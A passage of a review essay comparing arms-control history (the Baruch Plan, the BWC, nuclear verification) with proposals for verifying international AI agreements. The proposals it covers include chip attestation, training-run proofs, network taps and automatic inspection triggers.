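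The plan grew out of a report written that March by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and its advisers under David Lilienthal. They thought inspecting national nuclear programmes would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. This would make inspectors' work easier, because any government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed.

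The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons before agreeing on controls, and that the veto remain. On 30 December the commission approved a report supporting the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent to go any further and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

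According to Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The shock of the bomb and a sense of international crisis led people to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Support for these ideas then declined because of growing Cold War tension, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, domestic politics and too much secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations as well as the trust it needs from others. They acknowledge that the Baruch Plan is a single case and that the surviving historical record may be biased.

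Zaidi and Dafoe make better use of history than work that simply holds up the IAEA as a model. They chose a failed negotiation and considered several causes of the failure instead of looking for one that suited an AI proposal.

A later RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) puts more weight on the balance of power. It argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could each destroy the other. The two readings lead to different advice for AI. If the main problem in 1946 was that the political opportunity closed too soon, AI researchers should have a treaty ready before a crisis. If the problem was American dominance, a finished treaty may achieve little while one country is well ahead. The events of 1946 can't settle which reading is right, because the opportunity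 was closing while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly.

The Baruch Plan still influences AI proposals. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control in the same article that proposed "NPT+", although they recognised how much sovereignty governments would have to give up.

### Early work on military AI

Other scholars were asking whether treaties could limit AI in weapons. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, Matthijs Maas (2019) drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first two are that shared norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. The third is that complex military systems have accidents even with people nominally in charge, so a promise of "meaningful human control" is not enough.

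In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared successful and failed attempts to restrict many kinds of weapons. They considered a ban on all military AI unrealistic and suggested looking for narrower limits. A limit is more likely to succeed if governments think the weapon's horror outweighs its military value, and if they can define the limit clearly and check compliance.

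Scharre had already contributed to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with an appendix on arms control. It came out three years before OpenAI's founders published their proposal, and two of its five lead authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, worked at OpenAI. The appendix discusses why some weapons bans hold and others collapse, and notes that states generally rely on reciprocity because no outside authority can force them to comply. It also calls computer hardware "uniquely governable", since chips are physical objects that can be counted, tracked and inspected.

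But the appendix also omits an important lesson, which is surprising in a report about how to make promises verifiable. Brundage and colleagues count the prohibition of biological weapons among the most successful, while admitting that it hasn't stopped rogue regimes or terrorists. They do not mention in the appendix that the BWC has no verification system, or that the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme while it was a member.

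### The gap over biological weapons

The best evidence for the charge of neglect comes from AI governance scholarship itself. In April 2023, Baker wrote in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that some researchers had used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI, but that apparently nobody had looked closely at its verification. People had been suggesting AI treaties for years by then, so the criticism was partly fair in early 2023. Baker's study, published a month before the OpenAI post, filled much of that gap. It found that nuclear experience made AI verification look more manageable.

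Baker sensibly concentrated on nuclear weapons, because more than a dozen nuclear agreements require verification and states have over 50 years' experience of it. Outside the nuclear field, Baker counted only two major examples since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Choosing only systems that governments adopted leaves out the BWC protocol, which negotiators never finished. Researchers can learn a lot from adopted systems about how inspectors work, but much less about how negotiations over inspections collapse.

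Baker was aware of that danger. A footnote lists reasons why AI talks might fail even if verification were possible, including obstruction by political parties and "issue linkage", in which governments make agreement on one subject depend on another. Issue linkage badly damaged the BWC talks, where several countries wanted concessions on export controls. Baker put such problems outside the study's scope.

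Wasil and colleagues came closer to covering the whole record in 2024. Their five cases were the IAEA, the START treaties, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the BWC and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They examined each one's purpose and powers, how its members govern it, and what happened when a state broke the rules.

The Wassenaar Arrangement was an unusual and useful choice. Governments set it up in 1996 to coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods such as lasers. Members decide for themselves how to apply the controls, but they must agree by consensus on which goods to list. Russia, a member, has obstructed updates since it invaded Ukraine, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling it, so other governments have had to introduce some controls outside the arrangement. Wasil and colleagues conclude that heavy reliance on consensus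 can cause gridlock and prevent an agreement from adapting, a lesson that AI treaty designers are said to have missed.

Their account of the BWC is weaker. They write that in 2001 the United States rejected a protocol proposed by the VEREX scientists, but the rejected text came from the diplomats of the Ad Hoc Group. The mistake makes the episode look like an American refusal of a technical proposal. It leaves out the arguments over definitions, export controls and scientific aid, which are what an AI negotiator would most need to know about.

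Wasil and colleagues also say that BWC members are "required" to submit confidence-building measures (CBMs). They explain what these reports contain but don't mention that many governments submit none. Anyone who wants AI developers or governments to report voluntarily would learn more from this poor participation than from a list of the forms.

The term "confidence-building measures" can lead AI scholars to a different part of the arms-control record. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, recommends such measures for military AI and describes them as Cold War tools for avoiding accidental war. One example was advance notice of large military exercises. A neighbouring state could check the notice against the troop movements it saw, but a BWC member reading a report on a foreign laboratory usually can't see inside. A scholar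 who knows the Cold War measures well could therefore still expect too much from yearly reports.

Some critics noticed this focus on nuclear weapons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero accepted that the nuclear analogy offers some lessons for AI but urged people to also study how governments control biological weapons, cyberspace and outer space.

### Company posts and campaigns

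Much of the public debate about AI treaties comes from companies and campaigners, who write for a different audience than scholars do. The OpenAI founders' post refers to the IAEA as a model without discussing its failure in Iraq or the decades it took to gain its powers. Short blog posts rarely cover such history, so the omission doesn't prove that the founders were unaware of it. OpenAI employed people who had thought seriously about arms control, but it is unknown whether the founders consulted them.

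A false statement about arms-control history is better evidence that it was ignored than an omission is. In *We Need AI Treaties*, a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, the speaker says nuclear non-proliferation "happened largely because of technology". According to the speaker, rivals could not agree until engineers had found ways to count warheads and to tell whether a nuclear device was for a weapon or a power plant. This account treats arms-control verification and civilian safeguards as the same thing, the confusion Panda and McKeon complain about.

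It also gives technology too much credit. Satellites made the first American-Soviet limits on missiles much easier to accept, but Baker explains that when inspectors later visited missile bases, they relied mainly on looking, counting and measuring with simple tools such as tape measures. Those tools were not new in 1987, and the bigger change was that Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to let American inspectors in.

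Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly claims that verification technologies "enabled extraordinary international coordination" on nuclear development. It dates the start of the AI verification field to a month before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, about when Brundage and colleagues published their report. Campaigners who believe better instruments produced the nuclear treaties may put too little effort into diplomacy, even if the instruments they want for AI are worth building.

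Some informal writing is also well informed. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, correctly describes how American and Russian inspectors watched each other's missile factories for about two decades. The post credits verification with keeping a treaty in force without trust. That is true of much of the period, but the INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of developing a missile the treaty banned.

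Some of the campaigners' supporters also have direct experience of treaties, even if campaign statements cite little history. For instance, a former head of the OPCW signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

### Complaints from arms-control specialists

Specialists in nuclear policy tend to complain that AI thinkers use nuclear history too freely, which is almost the reverse of ignoring it. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Panda and McKeon tell AI verification researchers that they are doing "sorely needed technical work", but that "sometimes we don't love your nuclear-AI analogies". They still recommend the history of verification as one area where the analogy helps.

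In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss why leading figures in AI so often compare it to nuclear weapons. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks and should come first, as domestic governance did with nuclear weapons.

The history of 1946 supports them on the order of events but also shows a drawback. In August, while diplomats were still discussing the Baruch Plan, the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act. The Act put the American nuclear programme under a civilian commission, but it restricted nuclear information so tightly that even Britain, a wartime partner, was cut off. A strong domestic law can therefore make international cooperation harder if it treats secrecy as the main form of safety. Scholars have not neglected domestic regulation, which is one of the four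 groups in Hatz's review and the one with the most optimism.

Shaw and colleagues describe a "gaping disconnect" between two ways of thinking about AI risk, so the phrase is not evidence that AI governance scholarship ignored arms-control history. The first way of thinking, often called "doomerism", is about human extinction or a loss of control over the future. The second is about whether a terrorist group or weak state could use AI to build a nuclear weapon or engineer a pandemic. Shaw and colleagues think much of the practical work lies between the two. For example, AI could help a technically advanced country overcome obstacles to building a bomb, or change how a nuclear-armed government interprets a warning of attack.

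The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies started the "Asilomar process" to bring the different groups together. Its first meeting, on 8 and 9 April 2026, attracted more than 100 people from universities, think tanks, governments, American national laboratories and AI companies. The name comes from a 1975 conference at the same site in California, where scientists discussed precautions for research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. The organisers were also inspired by the Pugwash Conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957.

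The seven broad principles that followed the meeting call for meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and for AI developers to help anticipate risks. Shaw and colleagues, who helped organise the process, report that several governments and leading AI companies have endorsed continuing it. They also admit that the participants already believed AI would shape global security. Many companies and investors still don't see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. A second conference is due in April 2027.

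A roundtable of more than 60 people from the nuclear and AI fields, held in Washington two months before the Asilomar meeting, found gaps in knowledge on both sides. Participants judged the comparison between the two technologies "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They said that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers don't understand nuclear operations or how leaders make decisions in a crisis. Several called this a "translation problem". The discussion was mostly about AI inside nuclear forces, so it doesn't show that either group had neglected the history of treaties.

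### Were arms-control specialists slow to study AI?

Scholars began studying AI in weapons early. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, at a UN arms-control forum since 2014. Edward Geist, a historian who works on nuclear strategy, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2016 that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and that governments should manage it instead. Hatz's review probably understates this work because it excluded publications that mainly argued for extending existing agreements or law to AI weapons.

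Organised work on frontier AI seems to have come later. The Washington roundtable, the first Asilomar meeting and the Uppsala University event all took place in 2026, three years after OpenAI's founders proposed their agency. The Uppsala event led to the verification scores that Wan, Miars and colleagues published in *Trust but Quantify* (2026). These events suggest that established arms-control institutions were still building links with AI developers after the developers had begun asking governments for limits. But three events are too few to represent a whole field, and individuals such as Scharre had started much earlier.

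The Washington and Asilomar meetings also concentrated on how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons, a natural starting point for specialists in those weapons. How governments should control frontier AI itself is a different subject, so an AI researcher would have found less advice at these meetings on inspecting data centres.

There is some evidence that nuclear specialists still have limited practical experience with AI. In *One Nuclear Policy Thinker’s Approach to AI Use*, Panda (2026) describes a recent gathering of leaders from non-governmental nuclear policy organisations and concludes that most "are not yet using AI deeply". This is one person's impression and concerns AI as an office tool. Specialists who rarely use a technology can still study it, but they may find it harder to judge which inspection methods would work on it. Some frontier laboratories have begun hiring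 security experts who could help, but Shaw and colleagues report that qualified people are scarce and employers compete fiercely for them.

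## New ideas from outside arms control

While arms-control specialists were learning about AI, computer scientists were designing ways to check AI agreements that draw more on chip security and cryptography than on treaties. Some want chips to report on their own use, and others are looking for ways to prove that a training run followed agreed rules. Other proposals would change the agreements themselves, so that inspections start automatically or restrictions depend on test results. Each of these ideas has at least a partial precedent in older treaties.

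### Chips that report on their own use

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing a banned computation from a permitted one. They would need a record made while the computation ran, which the chip itself could keep.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes what existing chips can do. Nvidia's H100 counts its operations and measures its memory and power use. It also contains cryptographic keys that the manufacturer fused into it. When it starts up, the chip checks that its firmware (its basic software) has a valid signature, and it can then send a signed statement of what it is running. Cloud companies already use this process, called remote attestation, to reassure customers about data security.

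*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts the technique to treaties. When loading each job, an operator would declare whether it was training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the model and data would sit. Software on the machines would check that the model, data and code had the required properties and issue a certificate.

START I had a comparable rule for missiles. Missiles transmit performance data, called telemetry, during test flights. The treaty generally barred the two sides from encrypting this data and required them to exchange recordings. Reports from AI chips would go further by covering civilian work and continuing all year. They would also record what a machine had calculated, which seals and cameras cannot do.

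Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. These are some of the ratings:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Usable now |
| Finding large sites by their power consumption | Usable now |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near term |
| Tamper-resistant metering on the chip | Needs research and development |
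| Proofs about training runs | Needs research and development |
| Training that can start only when several parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies began at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

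Location checks could come sooner. A server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on chips to stop companies smuggling them to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company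 could do the checks. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Even honest reports from registered chips would not reveal unregistered ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they concentrate on monitoring known chips. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. They cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the buildings that housed only 15 per cent. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a full search would find more. However, satellites may miss a data centre that draws less than 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100s.

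### Hardware that rivals could both trust

Governments would also have to trust the chip that does the reporting. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to detect sabotage introduced during a chip's design or manufacture. The survey concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could alter the chip's materials or swap a part inside its package, and a software update could not repair the flaw.

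Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a device that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It would sit on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything that passed through. The inspector would receive only the hashes. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would let the operator watch the same signal and confirm that nothing else was leaking.

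Later, the inspector would choose some hashes at random and ask the operator to produce the original data inside a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records this way would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record.

This device would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out of the building through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the computation itself. Other safeguards would have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk. The device is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

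### Proofs about training runs

A log of what each chip did would not by itself show whether a training run had followed the rules. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check the run's history without showing inspectors the model:

1. At random moments, firmware pauses a chip, copies the part of the model in its memory and saves a hash of the copy.
2. The operator keeps a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals.
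3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the saved hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator supplies a hashed transcript of the run that produced it.
5. A separate computer repeats a few short segments of the run, starting from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next.

If W is the saved checkpoint and W′ is the repeated result, the segment passes when the distance between them is small:

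‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The tolerance, ε, is necessary because tiny hardware differences prevent two runs from matching exactly. The method works only if it is very difficult to invent a false history that leads to the same billions of numbers.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors this would take, assuming the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that is already twice Shavit's figure. If Shavit's other assumptions held, that count would double the number of inspectors needed.

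The operator would not want inspectors to see the transcript, so the repeated segments would run on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would output only whether the run had passed.

### The same problem with warheads

Nuclear scientists would recognise Shavit's trusted cluster as an information barrier. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing devices that would measure the radiation from a concealed warhead and show inspectors only a red or green light. The host country worried that the device might leak warhead design secrets, and the inspectors worried that the host had rigged the light. A jointly used AI cluster raises the same two worries.

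In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston suggested avoiding the electronics. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors would send neutrons through the warhead towards a set of detectors. The host would secretly load each detector beforehand with the "negative" of the pattern that a real warhead produces. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector, the host loads that detector with 700, and the total is 1,000. At another detector the figures might be 450 and 550. Every detector ends at about 1,000 with a real warhead, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A fake that let 400 neutrons through to the first detector would bring its total to 1,100.

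The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors would choose at random which set of detectors to use on the warhead being inspected and which on one they already accepted as genuine, perhaps from a deployed missile. Researchers tested the principle in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it.

The warhead method is safer for the host than Shavit's because the inspectors' equipment never records the secret, whereas a trusted cluster has to hold the model during verification. The warhead inspectors' task is also easier, because they only need to know whether two objects match, and there is no approved training run for a new model to match. Lawfare overstates the contrast between cryptography and human inspectors of nuclear weapons, since arms-control scientists were already trying to keep secrets from inspectors by technical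 means.

### Progress since 2023

Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a provably secure way to detect a forged transcript. A government determined to train a forbidden model might pay for a second computation to produce an innocent-looking transcript. If every run had to start from weights generated by a known random process, an operator could not present one long run as several short ones. Making the operator commit to its data in advance would also help, but this is hard in some forms of reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during training.

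Recent work, mostly meant to help scientists trust one another's results, has reduced the resources the checks require. In *SciCheck* (2026), a researcher periodically publishes one hash that commits to all the checkpoints from that stage of training. A random number generated after the commitment then determines which segments to repeat. The researcher can delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage.

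Spot checks are much better at finding large deceptions than small ones. If 5 per cent of a run's segments are false, checking 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance is 0.6 per cent. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) deal with this by fingerprinting the model at every update as well as repeating occasional steps. A cheat would then have to alter a large part of the model or risk breaking the chain of fingerprints. They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. The system slowed a 2-billion-parameter run by no more than 19 per cent.

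Their practical version relies on disguised software that they assume the trainer cannot forge. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but a government's hackers would attack that point. Full zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that trust but are usually too slow. Liu and Sharma cite one method that takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day.

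Companies have begun to build hardware for these checks. The engineering firm Amodo is making a pilot system that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

Proofs about training runs address the conflict between access and secrecy that made drug companies wary of the biological weapons protocol and still worries designers of compute agreements. Like chip reports, these proofs do not cover hidden chips, and they cannot control what people do with a model after training.

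### Inspections without an accuser

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, partly because a request is a public accusation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose that unusual patterns in compute use should automatically trigger an inspection. They developed this idea at the Alva Myrdal Centre's event in April 2026, so it comes from inside arms control.

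They looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They suggest a similar inspectorate for AI. A monitoring network would combine data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services with data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites when the network detected an anomaly or a state asked, and would visit the most important sites routinely.

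The test-ban treaty is a partial precedent. Its sensors detect suspicious events automatically, but member states judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, and only a state can request an inspection. Taking these decisions away from states would help most when the suspect has a powerful ally that other governments don't want to offend.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives some idea of how well an automatic alarm might work. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 and built a monitor from recordings of the current when the chip was idle or answering users, with no examples of training. The monitor still detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

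That is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, too many to manage. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. A treaty could require many chips to raise the alarm together, as they probably would during a large training run, but an operator might then try to stay just below the required number. The parties would have to decide how many alarms justified a visit, a dispute similar to the old one over whether to allow three or seven inspections.

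An operator could also corrupt the monitor before monitoring began. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed one run in which training and permitted work shared the chip. It still detected ordinary training, so a simple test of the alarm would not have exposed the problem.

Inspectors would have to investigate the alarms, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect recruiting them to be difficult. They put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An automatic trigger also doesn't solve the hardest parts of enforcement. The suspected country could still refuse entry, and other governments would still have to decide whether to punish it.

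### Restrictions tied to test results

Treaty limits can go out of date, and governments often cannot agree on new ones. They could instead agree in advance that restrictions will tighten when a model shows a dangerous ability. For example, a model that passed a certain score on a test of hacking skills might have to stay on secure computers, and its training might have to stop if it scored higher. Shavit suggests rules that combine compute and test results, so that a model trained with more than a set amount of compute on writing code could not exceed an agreed score.

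Arms-control treaties have used automatic conditions before. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the earlier Washington treaty failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. A condition in an AI treaty would tighten restrictions instead of loosening them, and it would depend on a test result that, unlike Japan's refusal, the parties might dispute.

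AI companies already make similar promises in their safety frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. The company chose the threshold and judged the result itself, which a rival government would not accept.

Hardware could supply some independent evidence about how developers test their models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could confirm which tests a developer ran, when during training, and with what results. An agreement might require developers to reach a minimum score on a safety test, or only to publish the confirmed results.

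MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent trial in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini without seeing its weights, using questions that Google could not see. Hardware attestation helped protect both sides' secrets. AVERI alone graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but part of the arrangement still depended on trusting Google.

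Conditional restrictions would make it easier for doubtful governments to sign, because a government that expects no dangerous models would expect to give up nothing. They could also take effect without another vote. But the tests would need updating, and a consensus rule could block updates as easily as it blocks new limits. The restrictions would not take effect if the tests missed a dangerous capability. Attestation can show that a developer ran a test, but not that the test brought out everything the model could do. Developers would also have to test during training, before there was a finished model to copy.

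### Can engineering widen the politics?

Panda and McKeon warn that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and their warning applies to all of these proposals. A better sensor would not have persuaded Russia to readmit American inspectors in 2022. Some new hardware could make the politics worse. Most leading AI chips are American designs, and Congress is considering location tracking to enforce export controls against China. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, after American politicians called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a treaty monitor inside the same hardware.

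Supporters of early research reply that it can widen the range of terms diplomats are able to accept. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that investing in verification now can affect what is politically possible later, partly by reducing costs and security concerns. Amodo names Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests that began in 1959, as a model. By 1962 Vela's scientists had found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that might be mistaken for explosions than American officials had assumed. This helped Washington reduce the number of inspections it demanded, although the two governments still could not agree on a number.

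Vela supports a modest version of the reply. The research narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. The sceptics' point about politics is also a poor reason to postpone the engineering, since chip metering could take until the 2030s and a political opening may not last that long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some research has to happen in sequence, so more money later could not fully make up for a late start. Sensors and network taps outside the chip look like the safer investment for now, because operators could add them to existing data centres and each government could build its own.

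In September 2026, Panda and McKeon proposed an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts. They want engineers to continue their technical work, and they think nuclear experience can help turn it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions. Panda had already written a background paper for February's Washington roundtable, according to FAS (2026), but that meeting was mainly about AI in nuclear forces.

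An exchange on verification could begin with how an inspector and a host can both trust a device that one of them built, a problem common to information barriers and AI chips. Nuclear specialists have worked on this since the 1990s and could explain which solutions failed. AI engineers could bring a working network tap or power sensor for the nuclear specialists to try to cheat.
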